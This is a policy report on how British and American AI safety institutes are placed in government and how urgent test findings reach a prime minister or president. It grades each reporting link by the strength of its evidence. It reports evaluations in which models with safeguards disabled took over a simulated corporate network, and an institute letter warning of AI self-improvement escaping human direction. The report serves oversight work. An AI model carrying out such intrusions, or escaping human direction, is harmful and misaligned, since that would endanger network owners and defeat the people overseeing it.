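# To whom AI safety institutes answer, and how an urgent finding reaches a head of government

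## What AI safety institutes do and what it means to answer to someone

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and advises its government on the results. Most of the models are large general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers check whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or escape human control. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten countries besides Britain had such bodies by late 2026. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, a small centre in the Commerce Department, has had three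 names in three years.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the market. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) stated that the British institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its mission was to "minimise surprise", and ministers hoped its tests would act as an early warning system.

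An institute with that job can discover that a model is dangerous but can do almost nothing about it. Whom it answers to matters in practice because the value of its warning depends on whether, and how soon, it reaches someone with the power to act.

### How an institute gets hold of a model

Before release, only the company has the model, so an institute needs the company's consent to test it. In Britain and the United States, companies give that consent voluntarily. The leading developers pledged "priority access" in 2023 to the taskforce that later became the British institute. The US centre, CAISI, is housed in the standards agency NIST and works through signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them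 on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure abilities that refusals and filters would otherwise hide. In August the White House finalised another voluntary framework, for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agree to testing because an institute's place inside government gives it leverage, since a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later. That is plausible, but the leverage holds only while no stronger government is pressing companies to refuse. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI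 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The British institute had no legal power to compel access during that time and still has none, so it cannot examine a model that a developer withholds or warn anyone about it.

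### What a capability finding looks like

A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something with security consequences. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, listed several testing methods: automated question sets; red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards; studies of how much more a model helps a malicious person than a web search would; and tests of agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision.

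The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of an AI safety institute's work. The models were tested on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or cyber range, with three separately administered groups of Windows systems. Its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to get in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. Without hints, it had to take administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled password of their main administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The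 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Several test conditions make those numbers look worse than a real attack would be. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. But the institute thinks that better tooling, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the models' performance, and it asked readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

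So the uncertainty runs in both directions, and officials can easily drop it when they brief a minister. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, while Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours. The shorter figure presumably describes a fast run. A minister who gets a one-line briefing will see only one of these figures, chosen by whoever writes it.

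The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, had helped review the network's design and published its own advice alongside the finding. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up, but added that it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The orderly publication left time to prepare these caveats, but an urgent finding may not.

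### The bodies above an institute

Three kinds of public body often link AI safety institutes to heads of government. A ministry (called a department in the United States) is a branch of government headed by a politician, usually a member of the cabinet. A standards agency sets measurement and technical standards. It normally belongs to a ministry, but scientists and engineers run its daily work, at some distance from politics. The most important one for this report is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A national security council brings the head of government together with senior ministers and the chiefs of the armed forces and intelligence services. It usually has a permanent staff who prepare its papers and follow up on its decisions.

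An institute's place in government determines how many people stand between its testers and the head of government. Araujo and colleagues found the British institute directly inside a ministry, the American one inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Japanese one inside an agency under the economy ministry. An intermediate agency adds at least one more person who has to pass a finding on. A national security council has the shortest path to the head of government, so it matters whether an institute has any regular contact with one.

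### Five relations behind "reports to"

When officials and journalists say that an AI safety institute "reports to" an office, they can mean at least five different things: that the office commands the institute, funds it, assigns its work, is told of its findings, or controls what it publishes.

In a hypothetical country, the AI safety institute is part of the science ministry. On a Friday evening, a tester there sees that an unreleased model has taken over a simulated hospital network without human help in four runs out of ten. The developer plans to release the model the following Thursday.

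The institute's director can order more tests, and so can the senior civil servant above the director and the science minister above them both. Command is the power to give such orders, and the line of command is the chain of people who hold it, up to the head of government. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so its staff take orders from inside that ministry.

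The national cyber agency hears about the result and wants the same test run against a simulated power grid. It sits outside the line of command, so it can only ask. This kind of request is tasking, and the director may accept, postpone or refuse it. Refusing may be hard if the agency supplies the institute's security clearances or classified computers. In practice, other agencies are involved in testing to varying degrees. At the US centre, according to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. NIST does not mention a right to give orders.

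In the invented country, the science ministry funds the institute. The amount hardly matters for one weekend, since the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. But Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and an institute without money for that work would have had nothing to run on the Friday. Whoever controls the budget therefore influences what the institute can find, even without giving it orders. In 2023 the British government promised its institute money for the rest of the decade, on condition that the institute continue to demonstrate the need for it. Three years later the government announced a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

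Notification means passing a finding to someone who must or should know it, whether or not that person can give orders. In the Friday case, candidates include the minister, the cyber agency, the developer (who could still delay the release) and the prime minister. For each of them, it matters greatly whether the tester's superiors must call or merely may. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the British institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public. This wording does not specify who decides what is appropriate, or by when. A defined urgent route would close that gap with a written procedure that sets the trigger, the sender, the recipient, the time limit and the fallback if the recipient does not answer.

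A duty to notify one person does not give permission to tell another. A tester who must tell her director may be barred from calling the cyber agency herself. The agreement with the developer may treat the model's details as trade secrets. If the test took place on classified systems, as the American agreements allow, the result can go only to people with the right clearance, and the duty official in the minister's office may not have it.

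Several people can have the power to block publication at once. The minister can refuse to approve a public statement, a security agency can classify the result, and the developer can invoke a confidentiality clause. All three can have honest reasons, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would also help the next attacker. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and that it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. But outsiders can't tell whether officials are withholding a finding for security or to avoid embarrassment. Anyone who can block publication can also close one route to the prime minister, who would learn of a published finding from the newspapers if all other channels failed.

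By Saturday noon in the invented country, the director has ordered new runs, which the ministry is paying for, and the cyber agency has sent its request. The developer knows about the finding, but nobody has published anything. The prime minister has not heard about it, though no one has broken a rule.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that officials at the US centre "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. This could mean command, in which case the office can choose what the centre tests, or notification, in which case the office receives copies of results and the centre's work goes on as before. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings, which is a worry about publication. Others hoped that closeness to the president would bring prominence and perhaps more money, on top of the centre's budget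 of $10 million a year. Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different relations. The centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began to ask why.

### What a line rests on

The claim about the White House office comes from two former officials whom the Associated Press did not name. Other lines between an institute and its superiors are based on an act of parliament. Because these sources are not equally strong, this report gives each line below one of five grades for the strength of its evidence.

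| Grade | What supports the line | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of the legislature | Another act |
| Executive order or cabinet decision | A formal instrument from the head of government or the cabinet | A new order or decision, sometimes overnight |
| Written terms | A lower document, such as terms of reference, a policy paper or an agreement between agencies | The consent of whoever signed or issued it |
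| Custom | Regular practice that officials acknowledge and no document requires | A change of staff or of mood |
| Press report only | Journalists' accounts, often from unnamed sources | Unknown |

The British founding paper of 2023 counts as "written terms". The informal line from the US centre to the White House, as the Associated Press described it, counts as "press report only". This grade differs a little from the other four because it measures how well outsiders can see a line rather than how firm the line is. A press report might reflect a secret order or only a few phone calls.

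A reporting line with a high grade is not necessarily fast, either. A statute can require an institute to send its minister an annual report and still be no help with an urgent finding on a Friday night. Two officials who have each other's mobile numbers may pass the finding on within ten minutes, though no document requires them to. That informal channel is lost when one of them changes jobs.

For each country, this report traces the chain from the person who runs the tests to the prime minister or president and grades each step. If even one step rests on custom, the whole chain depends on custom, however solid the law behind the other steps.

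## Answering to a minister: the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and a minister answers for it in Parliament. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under the Technology Secretary, a cabinet minister. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister that month, abolished both the department and the post. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. This brought the institute's staff closer to him, but the government's announcements have not made clear who gives their director orders.

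### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to the government's appointment notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The government also promised him "delegated authority", modelled on the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, so he could make decisions without sending each one up through the department.

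Because Hogarth reported to both the Technology Secretary and Sunak, he could have taken a warning to Sunak as part of his job if the Technology Secretary had failed to act on it. But each superior could also have assumed that the other was dealing with a problem. DSIT kept some control over Hogarth as chair. He had money in AI companies, so he and the department shared responsibility for identifying conflicts of interest, and he agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

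In November 2023 the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept Hogarth as chair, retained his external advisory board and promised to start looking for a chief executive. Hogarth's line to the Prime Minister may have continued, but the paper does not provide for it or specify whom the chair reports to.

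The department named one channel into the rest of government. The institute would work with teams such as the Central AI Risk Function to pass on what it learned about new models. That team was also part of DSIT, so the department's own officials would have been the first to receive anything sent this way.

### What belonging to a department means

The institute has no legal personality separate from the government's, so it cannot employ a scientist or sign a contract in its own name. When a developer agrees to share a model, its agreement is with the government. In contrast, Parliament created Ofcom, the communications regulator, by statute as a separate corporation, with duties that no minister can cancel by letter. The AI institute began with a ministerial policy paper, and a later minister announced its new name in a speech.

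Ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. MPs can question them about the institute in writing or in the chamber, and a civil servant who appears before a committee of MPs normally speaks for the minister. Because a minister will have to explain a dangerous result, she has a strong reason to want to hear about it early and an equally strong reason to control how and when it becomes public.

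Two senior civil servants in DSIT stood between the minister and the institute's director. The permanent secretary ran the department and was responsible for its spending, and each director general ran a large part of it under the permanent secretary. In August 2025 Ollie Ilott became interim director general for AI. He had been the institute's founding director and, earlier, a senior official in the Prime Minister's private office. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI opportunities and the institute as his responsibilities. So the official who had to pass on the institute's warnings was also in charge of promoting AI. Ilott may have managed both jobs well, but they would have conflicted if a bad test result had arrived in the week of a big investment announcement.

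A finding sent up through every level would have gone to the director, the director general, the permanent secretary and the Technology Secretary before it reached the Prime Minister. Officials can save time by copying everyone into one message, but each of the four could still have asked for another test or a softer summary before the finding went higher.

### How a minister renamed the institute

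On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Parliament got the details ten days later, in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee that scrutinised Kyle's department, DSIT. In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of DSIT.

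Kyle presented this as continuity. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the team had always focused on these priorities, and the announcement reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) quotes him as promising that its work would not change. That is hard to accept in full, because DSIT's founding paper in 2023 named four priorities for testing, and one was the effect of AI on society, including biased outputs, psychological harm and damage to democracy. The staff may already have dropped most of that work by 2025, but a minister still narrowed the institute's written remit and told Parliament afterwards.

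The letter also provides unusually clear evidence that the minister can give the institute orders. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. That order had merit, since an institute that tested only American companies' models could miss a dangerous one from elsewhere. But a minister with the same power could order the institute to stop a line of tests, and staff who wanted to refuse would have no statute to cite.

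### Links with the security agencies

Kyle named several security partners in the same letter. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would supply cyber security expertise. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, was already helping to assess whether AI could assist with science that has both civilian and military uses. A new criminal misuse team inside the institute would do joint research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its first subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

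Kyle described all of this as partnership and collaboration. His letter does not let the NCSC, Dstl or the Home Office give the institute orders, and it does not require the institute to tell any of them about a finding. They can task the institute, in the sense of asking it for work. The Home Office probably has the most influence of this kind, because it has a team inside the institute devoted to its subjects.

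The institute also depends heavily on these partners. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run some national security tests, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. For example, much of what an examiner must know to judge a model's advice on a nerve agent is secret. An agency that provides such knowledge will often learn the result too, which creates a second possible path to the Prime Minister. The NCSC could take a serious cyber result up through GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary, even if the institute's own minister were slow to act. Kyle's letter does not oblige the NCSC to do so.

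For a time the institute's connection to the intelligence agencies was also personal. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Ilott when Ilott moved up in 2025. The UK government's official biography of Beaumont, *Interim Director*, lists experience of leading through crises during major terrorist incidents. A director with that background knows whom to call in the agencies at night, but the institute loses much of that advantage when he leaves. Beaumont's post was interim, and the institute got a new director in August 2026.

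### The Prime Minister's AI adviser

From August 2025 to September 2026, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and split her time between the institute and the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street. Hogarth had reported to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary of the day in 2023.

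Someone in this double role can explain a test result to the Prime Minister in person, including the caveats a one-line briefing would leave out. Leung could also have raised a finding without waiting for the director general or the permanent secretary to clear it. That was an advantage over the ordinary chain, especially for technically complicated results.

Leung's appointment did not guarantee that an urgent finding would reach the prime minister. The government asked her to help Britain unlock the benefits of AI and prepare for its effects, and the short notice of her appointment includes no duty to report urgent findings. An adviser has limited time with a prime minister and has to choose what to raise. Leung may also be unreachable when a finding comes in, and the notice names no deputy.

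The role also depended on one person. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Burnham was still looking for one on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian. The planned job covered the effect of AI on graduate employment and its use in public services as well as the most advanced models. An outsider could do that job well without access to the institute's unpublished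 results, which Leung saw every week.

Leung also stepped down at an awkward time, when the British government was trying to keep the institute's access to new American models.

### The move to the centre of government

Burnham announced the abolition of DSIT in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), the government divided the department's work among several others and moved AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gained the right to attend cabinet. The post of Technology Secretary disappeared, ITPro reported in *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

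Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gave more detail. The institute would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses 10 Downing Street. An AI Taskforce in the same office would run the government's AI strategy and report to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, would chair the taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister. In August Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead it as director general.

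It is unclear from these announcements whether the institute is part of the taskforce or separate from it. Ilott was responsible for the institute at DSIT, so it would be natural for him to keep it. But the government described the institute's move separately from the taskforce's duties, and Leung has a different title in each body, which suggests that they are distinct. If the institute is part of the taskforce, its director answers to Ilott, and Vallance could take an urgent finding straight to Burnham. If it is separate, the director might answer directly to Romeo or Narayan, which would be a shorter chain than the institute ever had at DSIT.

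The taskforce's purpose is also a reason for caution. Its remit is to transform public services and increase growth, and the government compared it to the Vaccine Taskforce, which rolled out a new technology quickly. Any results the institute sends through the AI taskforce would pass through people whose success depends on wider use of AI. This problem predates the move, since DSIT already had it in Ilott's double brief.

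Hogarth's position is less clear. He was still chair in July, when Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported his warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. But he was given his direct line in 2023 as chair of a taskforce that no longer exists, and one of the two offices he reported to no longer exists either. The newly announced line to the Prime Minister is for Vallance, who chairs a taskforce whose main job is not testing for danger.

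The institute's management changed at the same time. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete was the new director. He had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, who had worked on safety in the original taskforce, became chief strategy officer. With Ilott, Leung and de Zoete, the government had three people in or near the institute who had worked for a prime minister. Such people know how to get a message into Downing Street quickly, but someone without their experience would still need a rule to follow.

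Government funding for AI security is also growing. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that the 2026 Budget had provided another £500 million for a package covering tests of advanced AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street gave no separate figure for the institute, so ministers may have considerable freedom to decide how much goes to testing.

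At the end of November, the institute's own website still described it as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had announced the department's end. A developer or foreign government looking there for the right minister to call would have found the wrong department.

### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote directly to the Prime Minister. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned about AI systems that might soon improve themselves without human involvement. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying Politico's account, reported three main points from the letter: that AI companies already use their own systems to build the next ones, that clear signs that the process has escaped human direction may appear only after it has begun, and that the institute knew of no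 reliable evidence that current safety methods could control much more powerful systems.

On Monday Burnham repeated the warning to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and asked the institute to publish its letter that afternoon. Within about a day, the warning went from the institute's leaders to the Prime Minister and then to the public.

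The letter is the best evidence that the institute can reach the head of government, but an urgent test result might not get to him as easily. The letter described a trend that the institute had watched for months, whereas an urgent result might have to reach him on a Friday night, before a release the following week. By his office's account, Burnham had also been talking to the institute "over recent days", and on the Saturday he had already called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter may therefore have repeated in writing what he had already heard. Narayan, Romeo or their officials may also have read a draft first, as they normally would with civil servants' advice to a prime minister.

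The timing suggests that moving an institute closer to a prime minister is not enough to get his attention. A few days before the letter, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, and Burnham thought that AI tools had probably helped the attackers. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgment that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. It also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to change his mind. By then the institute had been formally assigned to his office for four months. It is impossible to tell how he would have received the same letter in October, without an attack in the news.

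### What Parliament can see

MPs have no direct authority over the institute. They can question the ministers who do, but those ministers decide much of what MPs can question them about. Kyle and Burnham both told MPs about decisions they had already made. In 2025, Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed and placed his letter to Onwurah in their libraries. Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee and followed up in writing the same evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

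The interruption of model access in September shows how little MPs may learn from ministers alone. Politico reported the White House's request to American developers. In a published letter, the institute confirmed only that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. In October Narayan announced that the institute's scientists were testing the newest models again, and he admitted that a country relying on other people's technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent.

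Ministers may have had a good reason for saying so little, since a public complaint could have made the talks with Washington harder. But as a result, Parliament had to rely on journalists to find out whether Britain's early warning system was working.

Burnham's abolition of DSIT has complicated scrutiny further. Most Commons committees follow a single department, and Onwurah's followed DSIT. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, so at least two committees now have a claim to question him. MPs can divide the work sensibly between the committees, but each will need time to learn what the institute does.

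### The British chain, step by step

The table shows the chain at the start of December 2026, followed by the other routes by which the institute might reach the Prime Minister.

| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testers to the director, Henry de Zoete | Ordinary civil service employment | Written terms |
| Director to Ollie Ilott, head of the AI Taskforce | Ilott's earlier responsibility for the institute in DSIT; unconfirmed since the move | Custom at best |
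| Institute to the Cabinet Office | The Prime Minister's reorganisation of July 2026 | Executive order or cabinet decision |
| AI Taskforce to Antonia Romeo and Kanishka Narayan | The government's announcement of 24 July 2026 | Written terms |
| Romeo and Narayan to the Prime Minister | Long-standing constitutional practice | Custom, but very firm |
| **Other lines** | | |
| Ian Hogarth, chair, to the Prime Minister | The appointment notice of 2023, for the old taskforce | Written terms, possibly lapsed |
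| The Prime Minister's AI adviser | The appointment notice of 2025; still unfilled in late October 2026 | Written terms, but no holder |
| The directors' letters to the Prime Minister | One letter, in November 2026 | Custom at best |
| NCSC, Dstl and the Home Office | Kyle's letter of February 2025 | Written terms, for cooperation only |

The step from the director to Ilott is the weakest in the main chain, and it is the first step after a finding leaves the institute. The government could fix it by publishing one sentence that names the person the director reports to. The step from ministers to the Prime Minister also rests on custom, but every minister knows that the Prime Minister can dismiss them.

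None of these steps has a basis in statute, so the chain is easy to change. Burnham could bring the institute into his own office within days of taking power, and a successor who cared less about AI could move it out just as fast.

None of the documents that set out these lines of command specifies which test result must go to the Prime Minister, who must send it or how quickly. The Cabinet Office hosts COBR, the government's emergency committee, but someone must first decide that a result from a simulated network is an emergency. In a speech on 12 October, reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan promised procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them and help the people affected. These procedures would cover an agent that had already done harm in the real world, but a tester who had only seen a model cause such harm in a simulation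 would still have to rely on her director's judgement and the response of whoever he contacts.

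## Answering through a standards agency: the United States to early 2026

The director of the US centre answers to the head of the standards agency NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President. In October 2024 President Biden also gave the centre a written channel to his National Security Adviser, but he designed it for regular reports rather than emergencies.

### Why the centre went to NIST

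On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties. The same week, the department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute through NIST, at the President's direction. It planned for the institute to work on standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for risks (Department of Commerce, 2023).

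Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said NIST was chosen for its long history of developing standards. NIST also had recent experience with AI. Its researcher Elham Tabassi, who became the centre's first chief technology officer, had led work on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's lack of power over companies was probably an advantage too, since a developer risks less by showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot fine the company.

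A standards agency has little reason to practise raising an alarm, and its head has many other concerns. In March 2026 NIST briefed its outside advisers on AI. The same meeting also covered the restart of a research reactor and wildfire plans for a campus with only one road out, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026).

The centre also depends on NIST for money. NIST's budget officials told the advisers that the agency's core research funds had fallen by $13.25 million for the 2026 financial year. Its total budget had grown to $1.8 billion, but Congress had earmarked $663 million of that for outside recipients. NIST was working with the Commerce Department and the White House to concentrate its own funds on a few technologies, including AI. This probably protected the centre from the worst of the cuts, but it also gave the White House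 a say in NIST's spending.

### From the director to the President

Raimondo chose the centre's leaders herself. In February 2024 she named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. Kelly had been an economic adviser to Biden in the White House and had helped write the executive order. Her duties were to manage the centre and coordinate with other AI work in NIST, the department and the rest of government (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In April Raimondo named five more senior staff, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). She also issued the centre's strategy in May (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

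The Secretary was closely involved in the centre, although the NIST director formally stood between them. The NIST director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, so the head of this science agency is one of the department's senior officials. On paper, only two people separated the centre's director from the President, whereas at Britain's science ministry three had separated the institute's director from the Prime Minister.

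NIST had no permanent director for more than a year. In March 2026 its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, was still also serving as acting director, after 14 months. He told the advisers that he had concentrated on operations rather than the agency's long-term scientific agenda. Arvind Raman, an engineering dean from Purdue University, had taken over by mid-June, according to *NIST Organizational Updates* (Boeckl, 2026). An acting head can pass on a warning as quickly as a permanent one, but may find it harder to press the matter if the Secretary doesn't want to hear it.

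The US Constitution lets the President demand a written opinion from the head of any department, but does not oblige a secretary to volunteer one. A Commerce Secretary who heard about an alarming test result could take it to the President that evening, wait for the next cabinet meeting, or decide it was not important enough to raise.

| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testers to the centre's director | The Commerce Department's account of the director's duties, February 2024 | Written terms |
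| Centre's director to the NIST director | The Commerce Department's statement of June 2025 that the centre stays within NIST | Written terms |
| NIST director to the Commerce Secretary | NIST's place in the department by law, and the under secretary's title | Statute |
| Commerce Secretary to the President | The Constitution | Firmer than statute |

NIST's place in the Commerce Department is much more secure than the centre's name and mission. Congress would have to change the law to take NIST out of the department, but a secretary can rename or redirect the centre with a press release. It is therefore hard to accept that the centre is "an independent division" of the department, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it. A politician also appointed the centre's director, although its scientists may have been free to choose their methods.

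### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). It made the centre the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers" for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The memorandum is a presidential order to departments and agencies, so it counts as "executive order or cabinet decision" on this report's scale, and a later president can withdraw it.

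The centre would lead unclassified tests for risks that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Biden assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department. He told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to build up rapid classified testing of models' hacking abilities.

The memorandum also set out who had to pass results to whom. In several cases, they had to go to the National Security Adviser, who works in the White House and manages the National Security Council staff.

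| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | National Security Adviser, developers and, "as appropriate", other agencies | Risks found in tests of at least two unreleased models | Before deployment, on one reading |
| The centre | The developer | Government findings that a model could seriously harm public safety, with advice on reducing the risk | No time limit |
| The centre | The President, through the National Security Adviser | Summary of test findings, of any fixes needed and of how good the tests were | By 21 July 2025, then at least yearly |
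| Other agencies that test models | The centre | Their results | Within 30 days of completing a test |
| Energy Department | The President, through the National Security Adviser | Nuclear and radiological findings, and whether they call for corrective action | By 21 July 2025, then at least yearly |
| Commerce Department | The President, through the National Security Adviser | Its progress on all its tasks under the memorandum | By 21 July 2025, then yearly for at least five years |

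The duty to give the National Security Adviser feedback on early tests came closest to a defined urgent route. It named a sender and a recipient, and the recipient worked in the same building as the President. But the centre had to share feedback on the risks it found "and any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment", which could mean either that the adviser had to hear before the model's release or only that the feedback should cover fixes the developer could make before release. The duty was also attached to a first round of tests due by 22 April 2025. It set no threshold for seriousness, no deadline in hours or days, and no alternative recipient if the adviser was away.

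Under the memorandum, if the centre or another agency determined that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the centre would be the government's main channel for telling the developer. This is useful because the developer can delay a release or repair a safeguard faster than any official can. But the memorandum had no matching requirement to tell the President, or even the National Security Adviser, at the same time.

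Biden's staff had therefore written most of the parts of a route for urgent findings, but in separate provisions. They could have connected these provisions by requiring the centre to send the adviser any such finding the same day.

### What a yearly report can do

The centre's annual report to the President could not serve as an urgent route. In the invented hospital case, the testers had six days before the model's release. If the centre had just sent that year's report, it would not have had to mention the finding for almost twelve months. The 30-day limit for other agencies would also have been too slow, and it only got results as far as the centre.

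A regular report still has some value for emergencies, because officials who have never heard of a centre are more likely to put off dealing with its first urgent message. The adviser's staff would have to read about the centre's work at least once a year, so they would know what its tests measure and whom to ask about them. A summary of whether developers' fixes had worked would also help them judge the next warning.

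The memorandum named the centre as the sender of this report and did not require the NIST director or the Commerce Secretary to approve it. However, it listed the duty among actions for "Commerce, acting through AISI within NIST" (AISI was the centre's abbreviation at the time). The Secretary could reasonably have read that wording as permission to edit the report.

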